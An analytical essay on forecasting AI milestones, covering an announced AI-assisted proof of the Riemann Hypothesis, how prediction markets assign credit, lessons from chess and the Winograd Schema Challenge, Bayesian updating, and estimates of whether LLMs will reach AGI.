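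Anthropic did not expect the techniques behind this result to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the full problem. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line wouldn't have been enough, because a few zeros off the line would not change that percentage. These judgements about particular techniques may well have been correct, since published descriptions of the later proof present a different argument, but anyone who took them as forecasts of whether the hypothesis would be proved was badly misled.

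Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge's announcement gives the best available account of who did what, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

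The argument comes from one that the mathematician Stepanov used on an easier analogue of the hypothesis. His method constructs a function that has a repeated zero at every point to be counted. A function of limited complexity has a limited number of zeros, counting repeats, and this limits the number of points. The method is hard to apply to whole numbers because finding repeated zeros involves something like differentiation, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

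Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a toy version of the problem. He says he guided the work to the right setting for a similar argument. There, a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, could serve the same purpose as repeated zeros. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the final argument. He often writes "us" and "we", so his account doesn't establish who first had each of the early ideas.

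*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains how the parts fit together. The theta lifts, along with results about Galois representations and other established topics, limit how large certain sums over primes can get. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums past that limit, so there are none there. The zeta function's symmetry then rules out zeros on the left.

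The proof draws on a great deal of earlier work, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the published results the proof uses. One very recent ingredient was a determinant that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Alpöge's timeline runs from that announcement to 16 November. A rival company's AI may therefore deserve some of the credit too.

Commentators described Levent Alpöge's collaboration with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis in different ways. Marcus (2026) argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance. Häggström (2026) attributed the proof in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* to "judicious and patient prompting" of an AI model. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and didn't mention Claude. The number theorist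 who blogs as Persiflage (2026) compared Alpöge in *Initial Thoughts on RH* to someone who finds a book containing the proof and takes it off the shelf. After a reader complained, Persiflage agreed that the comparison wrongly suggested a lack of agency and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement.

In August, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis with only encouragement and failed, which gives Marcus some support. But Alpöge may have had a stronger model by October, and he had OpenAI's new results to work from. Whether Claude would have succeeded without him is a solo question, like whether LLMs would reach AGI without a rival. Testing it now would require a model that has never seen the proof.

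### What forecasters expected

Forecasters expected a proof much later than it came. Just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Navier-Stokes was also a surprise. In June 2026, a Manifold market with 67 traders put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 27%, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator* page.

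Forecasts were later when the question set conditions on the method. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance of "yes" on isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* On two related questions listed on the same page, forecasters expected someone to solve the next Millennium problem by September 2031, but expected an AI working independently to solve one and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal only by June 2035. The second forecast came from just 20 people, and the question required both autonomy and publication, so the gap of almost four years doesn't show how much either condition mattered.

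Traders did better on who would get the credit. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* stood at 1.7% for a human alone, 3% for an AI, 20% for a collaboration and 75% for no proof. Collaboration therefore had 81% of the probability assigned to a proof, up from 57% in October 2025, when it stood at 8% and the other two at 3% each. So these traders thought a proof was unlikely, but increasingly expected a collaboration if there was one. Only 16 to 20 people had traded, so this is at best weak evidence of skill.

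### Six markets on the same two proofs

The table applies the rules of six Manifold markets to the two proofs. "Not covered" means that the market is about another problem.

| What the market requires | Navier-Stokes | Riemann | Earlier price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human, an AI or a collaboration is first, by 2028 | Not covered | Collaboration, if a journal publishes it in time | 20% for collaboration, February 2026 |
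| An AI solves a Millennium problem with no human help, before 2035 | Probably qualifies, depending on the training data | Doesn't qualify | Related markets: 50% for 2030, 76% for 2040 |
| People may prompt the AI but add no mathematical insight, before 2030 | Probably qualifies, once a journal publishes it | Probably doesn't qualify | 31%, July 2025 |
| AI does more than 90% of the work on a listed conjecture, before 2027 | Not covered | Doubtful | 29%, April 2026 |
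| An AI writes out the proof by the end of 2025 | Not covered | Too late | 1%, December 2025 |
| OpenAI is first, before 2027 | Not covered | NO | 3%, April 2026 |

By Alpöge's account, humans and AI both contributed substantially, which meets this market's definition of a collaboration. But the market goes to whichever approach first produces a proof that meets all the conditions, including publication in a prestigious journal. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician working separately, has a 940-page manuscript on the same problem. He says it is far from ready, and Persiflage doubts that anything will come of it. If Masullo did repair it and publish before Alpöge, someone reading the rules literally could award the market to "Pure Human Effort".

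Another flaw in the market is that a share in "No proof" can never pay out, because the rules void the market if there is no proof by the deadline. Traders still priced it at 75%, apparently treating it as an ordinary answer. Under the written rules, the other three prices should be the probabilities of each way of assigning credit if there is a proof, and should add up to 100%.

The **no human help** rule allows people only to design the AI and train it on publicly available knowledge. Read strictly, this would exclude even a prompt, but according to a clarifying comment on the page, a human "cannot provide any part of the solution". The Riemann proof would break the rule because Alpöge provided part of it. OpenAI's mathematicians apparently provided none of the Navier-Stokes proof. But Buckmaster's drafts weren't public, so if OpenAI had trained its model on them, the solution would break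 the rule even if nobody helped the agents during those 88 hours.

Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* explicitly allows prompting but forbids people from adding "new mathematical insights". This is a better clause, because everyone has to prompt a model. The Navier-Stokes result satisfies it if OpenAI's account is complete. The Riemann result probably doesn't, since Alpöge's choice of setting was a mathematical insight even though he expressed it in prompts. The market's price rose from 31% in July 2025 to 50% that September.

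The market also requires either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted" submission to the Clay Institute. The institute doesn't accept solutions sent to it directly, so in practice OpenAI's proof has to be published in a journal. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* handles dates better because it uses the date the qualifying paper first became public, including as a preprint. A delay in journal publication therefore wouldn't move a 2026 result into a later year.

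A requirement that an AI do more than 90% of the work is hard to apply because nobody has defined a unit for mathematical work. Claude probably wrote almost all the lines of Lean in the Riemann proof, but Alpöge could easily have contributed more than a tenth of the ideas. Because so much depends on judgement, it helps that the creator of Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* has promised not to bet. In March 2026 the creator added that a proof might count as a collaboration if it depends on human-written work less than three months old. OpenAI's determinant was six weeks old when Alpöge finished, but the new rule doesn't apply if an AI wrote it.

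The market may resolve YES even without the Riemann proof, because its list also includes the Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge refuted that conjecture in July 2026 using Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Anthropic says the prompt included encouragement like Sumner's. If Alpöge contributed little beyond that, the refutation is a stronger case for YES than the Riemann proof. On Coinrithm's copy of the market, the price for a solution before 2027 was 29% in April and 21% in June.

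**Copying a human proof.** Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* put almost no limits on how the AI produced the proof. If a person had proved the hypothesis and an AI had then recited the proof from memory, the answer would have been YES. The creator confirmed that this included a model trained specifically to repeat the paper. The price therefore roughly estimated the chance that anyone, human or AI, would prove the hypothesis in time. Nobody had proved it by the end of 2025, so the rules required a NO.

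However, this market counted a proof as valid only if the Clay Institute accepted it as meeting the requirements of its prize. If the deadline had been a year later, Claude would have written a correct proof in time, but the answer would still have been NO.

The rules of Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* are the easiest to apply. The first valid proof to become public decides the answer, and this one came from Anthropic. Alpöge built on an OpenAI result, but that makes no difference because the rules don't require judging who contributed most.

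### The Clay Institute's rules

To win a Millennium Prize, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet and then gain broad acceptance among mathematicians during a waiting period of at least two years. The Clay Mathematics Institute appoints a committee to examine the solution and decide on an award only after that period, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he declined it.

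The Clay Mathematics Institute has been cautious about both new proofs. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described that problem as "apparently" settled and the institute's own process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute responded to the Riemann proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), calling the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but expecting an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that its rules date from a time when computer proof-checking was far less developed, but said the principles behind them still hold and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

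A Lean check addresses the first of these principles but does little for the second. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, produced a 265-page guide to the proof within two days, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. A much shorter Lean proof followed on 25 November, though it is still far too long for people to understand.

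Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, told *The New York Times* that it was outrageous to release a proof that Alpöge didn't fully understand. Persiflage replied that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, but that proof and understanding are now separate. Forecasters also have to separate the question of whether a proof exists from whether mathematicians understand it, because the answers can differ.

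Suppose, with invented dates, that a journal publishes a readable version of the Riemann proof in June 2028.

| What the question waits for | When it could settle |
|---|---|
| A public proof that passes independent checks | November 2026 |
| Publication in a journal | June 2028 |
| A Millennium Prize | June 2030 at the earliest |

The proof is the same in every row. A forecaster who gave a 95% chance in December 2026 that the prize question would settle by 2029 would be mistaken about the rules, however confident they were about the mathematics.

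Traders may have made that mistake with real money. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* shows a contract that pays only when the institute announces an award. In June 2026 its prices were 3% for an award before 2027, 13% before 2028, 33% before 2029 and 38% before 2030. Because of the institute's two-year wait, an award before 2028 required a solution published before 2026, and nobody had published an accepted solution to any of the six remaining problems by then. Unless the institute waived the wait, the first two prices should have been close to zero. An award before 2029 required publication before 2027, so 33% also looks much too high.

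The contract also excludes counterexamples and disproofs, and OpenAI proved that smooth flows can break down, which sounds like a disproof. The institute's official description of the Navier-Stokes problem accepts a proof of either smoothness or breakdown, so OpenAI's result should qualify, but a strict resolver might disagree. OpenAI has also decided not to seek the prize, but the contract can still resolve YES if the institute announces an award and the winner turns down the money.

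### Scales of autonomy

Some mathematicians and AI companies have tried to describe an AI's contribution to a result in detail. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers proposed rating each result separately for autonomy and novelty. The autonomy scale has three grades: mainly human work, collaboration between people and AI, and essentially autonomous work by AI. The novelty scale runs from negligible to a landmark breakthrough. The researchers also proposed publishing a card that documents the exchanges between people and the AI alongside each result.

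On these scales, the Riemann proof is a collaboration and a landmark. The Navier-Stokes solution is also a landmark, and is essentially autonomous if OpenAI's account is complete. These ratings are enough to resolve the market that offers human, AI or collaboration as answers. They don't help with the 90% rule, because "collaboration" covers work in which the AI did half and work in which it did nearly everything. A card with the actual prompts would help more, because a resolver could check whether Alpöge told Claude which setting to use or Claude suggested it to him.

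Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He distinguishes solutions that came mainly from AI from joint work with people, and lists literature searches and translations into Lean separately. He also notes cases where someone later found an existing solution in the literature, which is useful because the model may have found or remembered an answer that seems original. But searching the literature can't show whether a model learned from private drafts, which is the unresolved issue with Navier-Stokes.

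Author lists are a poor guide to who did the work. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI has signed its recent mathematical results with the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. A market that relied on author lists could credit three similar pieces of work to a company, an AI and a group of people. Thousands of mathematicians have also signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, which says that credit should belong to humans and never to automated systems. Under that principle, an AI that did all the work would still not be listed as an author.

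David Holmes, one of the declaration's authors, told Quanta that authorship has traditionally combined several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for errors and answering questions about the work. Hexagon, a new site for mathematical preprints, already separates some of these roles. It requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the paper that person understands.

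A question writer could separate the roles in the same way, for example by asking whether any person supplied a mathematical idea that the proof depends on. Alpöge's account supports answering yes for Riemann, and the resolver wouldn't need to estimate a percentage. OpenAI's account supports answering no for Navier-Stokes, but a resolver would need to see what the company used to train its model to be sure.

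## What to conclude when a target is reached by an unexpected route

People who forecast whether an AI will win a chess match or a mathematics medal usually care less about the win itself than about what it would show, such as whether the AI has common sense or can reason about anything it meets. Nobody can check for these abilities directly, so forecasters choose a target that anyone can check and that seems to require one of them. This works only if an AI without that ability would probably fail.

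A program that reaches a target by an unexpected route may lack the broader ability the target was meant to show. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern give the example of captchas, the distorted digits that websites use to keep programs out. A person needs some mental effort to read them, but a program trained on an enormous collection of distorted digits might read them equally well and be able to do nothing else.

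### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He helped design a program meant to imitate how a grandmaster thinks. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program able to do that would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even then.

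Search was the method that worked. A chess program lists the legal moves, then the replies to each, and so on, and uses a formula to score the final positions. It picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well. According to the Computer History Museum, a player has up to 38 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead can mean scoring about two million positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that the opponent could easily refute, which can cut the choices at each step from 38 to about six, and the total positions to about 1,300. Programmers also tried adding human knowledge of the game, but rules of thumb sometimes led a program to reject a brilliant move because it looked bad, and programs with this knowledge lost to ones running on faster computers.

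IBM's Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs from 20 years earlier, on much faster hardware. It lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. In May 1997 it won the rematch 3.5–2.5, examining 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Expert commentators had unanimously predicted an easy win for Kasparov, and EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* reports that one expected him to win every game.

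Hofstadter changed his mind about chess after Deep Blue won a single game in 1996. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, in an article The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now believed that a computer could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Simon admitted that he had expected computers to match people through selective thinking, not brute force. He still said Deep Blue was thinking, because it discarded useless lines of play.

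Deep Blue had no general ability. Davis points out that it couldn't explain what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Its engineers knew this before the match, so the victory couldn't change anyone's estimate of how generally intelligent Deep Blue was. But the victory did show that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence, so skill at chess isn't evidence of general intelligence in any later system.

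### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed a test in 2010 that he hoped no program could pass by a shortcut. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", people see immediately that "it" is the trophy. If the last word is "small" instead, "it" is the suitcase. The test includes one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the first object mentioned will be right only about half the time.

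Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern also tried to make the test "Google-proof", so that a program couldn't find the answers using statistics from a large body of text. In 2012 they wrote that the strongest form of their claim was that anything that passed was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense". They settled for the weaker claim that it would be doing something we would call thinking in a person. They allowed any method, but thought the most likely one was to give a computer explicit knowledge about space, time, emotions and so on, with procedures for reasoning about it.

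For years the test looked very hard. At the only formal contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a qualifying set of pronoun problems. On a standard set of 273 sentences, a language model reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November. People score around 95%. Developers had first trained both models to predict text, using a huge amount of writing, and then trained them further on pronoun problems.

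Vid Kocijan, who had built the 72.5% system as a graduate student, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) with Davis, Morgenstern and others. They concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to mark but didn't adequately measure common sense. The test's designers had taken the sentences as a stand-in for common sense in general, without a solid argument for the connection. They had also assumed that computers would have to resolve pronouns the way people do.

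Some of the sentences were also flawed. In one, a storm blows a tree through a roof and the reader has to decide which one needs to be "repaired". Word association is enough to answer correctly, because people write about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Researchers found 37 sentences like this among the 273. When another group corrected for lenient marking, leftover clues and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data, the models' scores fell significantly. But as Kocijan and colleagues note, that group studied models trained on labelled examples of the task, so we can't tell from its results whether later LLMs have common sense.

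Hofstadter warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would attract engineers who would find "clever tricks" for one narrow problem and leave language understanding alone. Kocijan and colleagues say he was correct. He was certainly right that a program could pass without settling whether it understood anything. But the method that passed wasn't a trick for pronouns, since the same basic method, on a larger scale, later produced chatbots, programming assistants and mathematical proofs. In 2019 the scores were weak evidence that a particular model had common sense, but fairly good evidence that text prediction would be useful for many other things.

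### Working out the update

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a test result should change their estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system has general ability. They expect a system with general ability to have a 90% chance of passing a certain test, and a system without it to have a 10% chance. Among 100 systems like this, 20 would have the ability, and 18 of those would pass. Of the 80 without it, 8 would pass. So if the system passes, the probability that it has general ability rises to 18/26, or about 69%.

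Now suppose researchers study how the system passed and find that the test was much easier than it looked, and that a system without general ability had a 60% chance of passing. Then 48 of the 80 systems without it would pass, and the probability that a passing system has general ability is 18/66, or about 27%. The pass still raises the probability, but by 7 percentage points instead of 49.

The ratio between the two chances of passing determines how far a pass should move the forecast. In the original estimate, a system with general ability was nine times as likely to pass as one without it. After the discovery, it was only one and a half times as likely. If the two chances were equal, a pass should not change the forecast at all.

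A system that uses a shortcut may still have general ability. A student who understands geometry may recognise a question from an old exam and write down the answer from memory. The table keeps the original 20%, 90% and 10%, and splits the passes by route.

| Result | Chance if it has general ability | Chance if it doesn't | Probability of general ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, and researchers find no shortcut | 75% | 2% | 90% |
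| Passes by a shortcut | 15% | 8% | 32% |
| Fails | 10% | 90% | 3% |

With these numbers, even a pass by a shortcut raises the probability from 20% to 32%. Such a pass could instead lower the probability if, for instance, systems with general ability hardly ever took shortcuts.

The three results have probabilities of about 17%, 9% and 74%. Weighted by these, the probabilities in the last column average 20%, the forecaster's starting probability. In any consistent set of numbers, this average equals the starting probability, so if some results would raise a forecast, others have to lower it. Someone who wouldn't change their mind after any kind of success therefore can't consistently treat failure as evidence either.

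### Explaining away every success

That rule is a good check on people who dismiss each new achievement as a shortcut. The Computer History Museum describes a pattern in which people stop calling a technique intelligent once it becomes common. After the 1996 match, the philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go or a tax return that didn't lead to an audit. A computer beat a world champion at Go in 2016. Hofstadter moved chess down his list and left music and literature at the top.

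Lowering the status of chess as a test of intelligence was reasonable, because Deep Blue's design was known and it could only play chess. The same response is harder to justify for an LLM, since nobody can tell from its design how it solved a particular problem. Anyone who claims that it used a shortcut should be able to point to evidence, such as a sharp drop in its score when the questions are reworded. Anyone who took LLMs' poor proofs in early 2025 as a sign of a basic limit should have become at least somewhat less confident of that when LLMs wrote good proofs that July.

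Forecasters can guard against both errors by writing down in advance what they would conclude from each result. After Morgenstern presented the Winograd challenge at a conference in 2012, a researcher in the audience asked whether its designers would be convinced that a system was intelligent if all they knew was that it had passed. If the designers had written down an answer, they might have noticed how much weight they were putting on a single task.

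### Two advance statements about the Olympiad

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and described how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) It might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He would take a gold as a sign that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on steadily scaling up machine learning. He would also suspect that he had been too confident about the future in general.

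He also expected to learn little from a gold about the deep nature of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on computer proofs. Silver or bronze wouldn't change his mind at all. If an AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would shift his view in the same direction, but by less. This is close to what happened in 2025, though he hadn't said how much less he would shift.

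Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Christiano was therefore treating a gold as about twice as likely in futures where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in futures where it doesn't. Because he gave a gold an 8% chance, he was also committed to lowering his 25% to about 23.7% if no AI won one. His statement separated results by medal and difficulty but not by method. This was an important omission, because a gold from an LLM, which can do far more than mathematics, would count the same as one from a specialised theorem prover.

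Greg Burnham did distinguish between methods in an article for Epoch AI published just before the 2025 contest. He wrote that a gold for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, might teach us nothing new. AlphaProof had solved the hardest problem of 2024 with a long, tedious case-by-case analysis unlike any of the seven solutions in the graders' guide. A gold for an LLM would mean that LLMs were getting better at proofs. He would be much more impressed by a creative solution from either kind of system, because that would suggest AI could make discoveries in other fields.

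After two LLMs won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Burnham applied these standards in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems. He rated the five that the LLMs solved between 5 and 25, and the one they missed at 50. Google's Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 that May. Burnham concluded that the contest gave the models almost no chance to show a new ability, because they could already do problems as hard as the first five and the sixth was far too hard. He was more impressed by their reliability, since they had only one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that no program can check automatically.

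But Burnham didn't stick to his advance statement entirely. He had given LLMs only a 5% chance of solving problem 3 or 6, and had written that solving either would at the very least be a leap forward in writing proofs. LLMs then solved problem 3, and he decided that it had been an easy one. This was a fair judgement, since the rating was Chen's and the first article had warned readers to look at the particular problems. Still, an advance statement should prevent this kind of reinterpretation. Burnham had used a problem's position in the exam to judge its difficulty, and that year position was a poor guide. If he had written "a problem that Chen rates 35 or higher", he wouldn't have needed to reinterpret anything.

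### Results that were already within reach

One commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* thought the gold had obviously been coming and shouldn't change the mind of anyone who was paying attention. The commenter had expected LLMs to manage difficult proofs that use routine techniques, and had bet on a gold when the market was at about 20%, so this wasn't just hindsight. The commenter argued that if known methods can reach a result, the date depends mostly on developers' skill and priorities, and reaching it is little evidence about the limits of LLMs. Another reader replied that a gold in July 2025 was better evidence for LLMs than one six months later would have been. The commenter accepted a small update, because long proofs might require some ability to work independently.

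In terms of Bayes' rule, the argument is that LLMs were nearly as likely to win gold if their progress would later stall as if it wouldn't. This is sound for someone who expected the result, and Burnham's analysis of the problems supports it. But someone who had given an LLM a 5% chance of winning gold, because they thought LLMs couldn't write proofs, should have changed their view substantially.

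The argument also doesn't show where the limit is. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls arriving at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and being unable to help the research mathematicians there. He was right that a medal is weak evidence of research ability, even in a person. But anyone who concluded from this that AI was a long way from research mathematics was wrong, because OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem fourteen months after the contest.

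### Scoring the outcome and the route separately

A forecaster can be right that AI will reach a target and wrong about how, or the reverse. Hofstadter's 1979 speculation left open whether a computer would ever beat everyone at chess, so only his forecast of the route can be marked, and it was wrong. Simon was wrong about the route and 30 years too early about the outcome. To keep the two scores apart, forecasters and the people who run a question can follow these steps:

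1. **Record the forecasts.** Each forecaster answers a pair of questions, one about the outcome and one about the route.
2. **Record the conclusions.** They also write down how each route would change their view of the larger issue, such as whether the system has common sense.
3. **Add a follow-up test.** For the Winograd challenge, it could have been whether the first system to pass would also answer open questions about a story, with no extra training. This makes the supposed link between the target and the ability something that people can forecast and score.
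4. **Settle the outcome, then the route.** Each forecaster gets a separate score for each.
5. **Compare conclusions.** Forecasters who depart from what they wrote in advance say so and give their reasons.

As an example, take two invented forecasters just before the 2025 Olympiad. Ines is impressed by AlphaProof and gives a 75% chance that some AI will win gold. If one does, she gives only a 15% chance that an LLM will be first. Tom doubts that any AI is ready and says 20%, but if one does win, he gives an 80% chance to an LLM. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. An LLM won gold first, so the scores are:

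| Question | Ines's forecast | Ines's score | Tom's forecast | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will any AI win gold? | 75% | 0.06 | 20% | 0.64 |
| If so, will an LLM be first? | 15% | 0.72 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Bundled: will an LLM be the first AI to win gold? | 11% | 0.79 | 16% | 0.71 |

Ines and Tom look almost equally bad on the bundled question. The separate scores show that Ines was right about the outcome but wrong about the route, and the reverse was true of Tom. If this pattern held over many questions, Ines would be the better person to ask when AI will be able to do something, and Tom would be better to ask what kind of AI it will be.

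## Estimates of whether current methods will be enough

Published estimates of the chance that current methods will produce AGI range from roughly zero to 95%. Much of that range comes from people answering different questions, though some of them really do disagree.

### What the published numbers measure

The 95% is the late-2024 median on Barnett's Metaculus question about whether the first AGI will be based on deep learning. It is a credit probability because the question is about the first AGI, whenever it arrives. Deep learning is also a very broad layer, which makes a high number easier to justify.

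The best-known low estimate comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It included a survey of 475 people. About 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and more than 60% saw a need for symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, van der Weij noted in a forum summary.

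Fortune (2025) presented the survey as support for Yann LeCun, who had said that scaling up LLMs wouldn't be enough to reach human-level AI. But the survey question was about scaling up all current approaches, not just LLMs, and it didn't cover other ways of improving them. The 76% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't mean that researchers put the chance of success at 24%. As a made-up example, if the 76% each gave scaling a 20% chance and everyone else gave it 70%, the average would be 32%.

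*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, predicts that LLMs will never reach superintelligence. In a comment on it, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the key paradigm if AGI arrives before 2035. The commenter is identifiable as Greenblatt because he links to Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) as his own post. He included LLMs with a lot of further training on practical tasks, and counted full automation of AI research as AGI. He found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He guessed 30% for superintelligence made basically by scaling LLMs.

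In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, a more sceptical writer, estimated about a 20% chance that LLMs would scale to a transformative technology or beyond.

| Who | Method | Kind of probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters on Barnett's question, 2024 | Any deep learning | Credit | 95% |
| Manifold traders, early 2026 | A transformer | Credit, for AGI by 2049 | 44% |
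| Greenblatt, 2025 | LLMs with further training | Credit, for AGI before 2035 | 65% |
| AAAI survey, 2025 | Scaling up current approaches | Solo, no deadline | 76% of people say unlikely |
| Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi, 2025 | LLMs | Solo, no deadline | 20% |
| Byrnes in *Foom & Doom 1*, 2025 | LLMs with any additions | Solo, no deadline | Near zero |

One person could hold the first three views in the table. LLMs are a kind of deep learning, so 65% for LLMs and 95% for deep learning would leave 30% for other deep networks and 5% for everything else. LLMs don't have to be transformers, so 44% for transformers is also consistent. The estimates cover different periods, which makes them easier to reconcile, because LLMs' share should probably fall the longer AGI takes. The same person could also agree with the majority in the AAAI survey if they expected LLMs to succeed only with new training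 methods.

Byrnes and Greenblatt can't both be right, because both define LLMs broadly, and if LLMs can never reach AGI, as Byrnes argues, they have no chance of reaching it first. Part of the disagreement comes from their different targets, since Byrnes is writing about superintelligence, and Greenblatt's estimate for that is also much lower than his estimate for AGI.

Another comment in the discussion put the chance of AGI within ten years at around 20% if progress on LLMs fizzles. This is consistent with Greenblatt's 65% if AGI has about a 42% chance of arriving by 2035. LLMs would then get there first in 27% of all futures (65% of 42%) and something else would in 15%. LLMs don't get there first in the remaining 73% of futures, and 15/73 is about 20%. This calculation is approximate because it treats "LLMs fizzle" and "LLMs don't get there first" as the same event, though a rival could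 overtake LLMs while they were still improving. Even so, someone who accepted both figures and gave AGI by 2035 an 80% chance would need to explain how the three estimates fit together.

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack, and that developers are compensating with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. He bases this on the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. He treats the cortex as a single learning algorithm that is more or less the same throughout and starts out random. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet the same design allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets.

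Byrnes thinks an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help. He thinks LLMs will never be able to carry out projects like this.

Byrnes gives language as one example of the difference. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. He says an LLM trained on no grammatical language would never produce any. A reader replied that in a 2017 experiment, neural networks sharing a simulated environment had developed meaningful signals from scratch. That is evidence that neural networks can learn to communicate without imitating people, but the signals were far from a human language.

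The brain is proof that some method other than LLMs can produce general intelligence, but not that LLMs can't. Byrnes says he won't argue in the essay that they can't, but he later argued for part of that claim, saying that nobody can turn a system that learned by imitation into one that keeps learning on the job just by training it on checkable tasks. A reader of Astral Codex Ten agreed that LLMs need a new design to learn continually, but knew of no reason why developers couldn't build that design into an LLM, which Byrnes believes they can't do.

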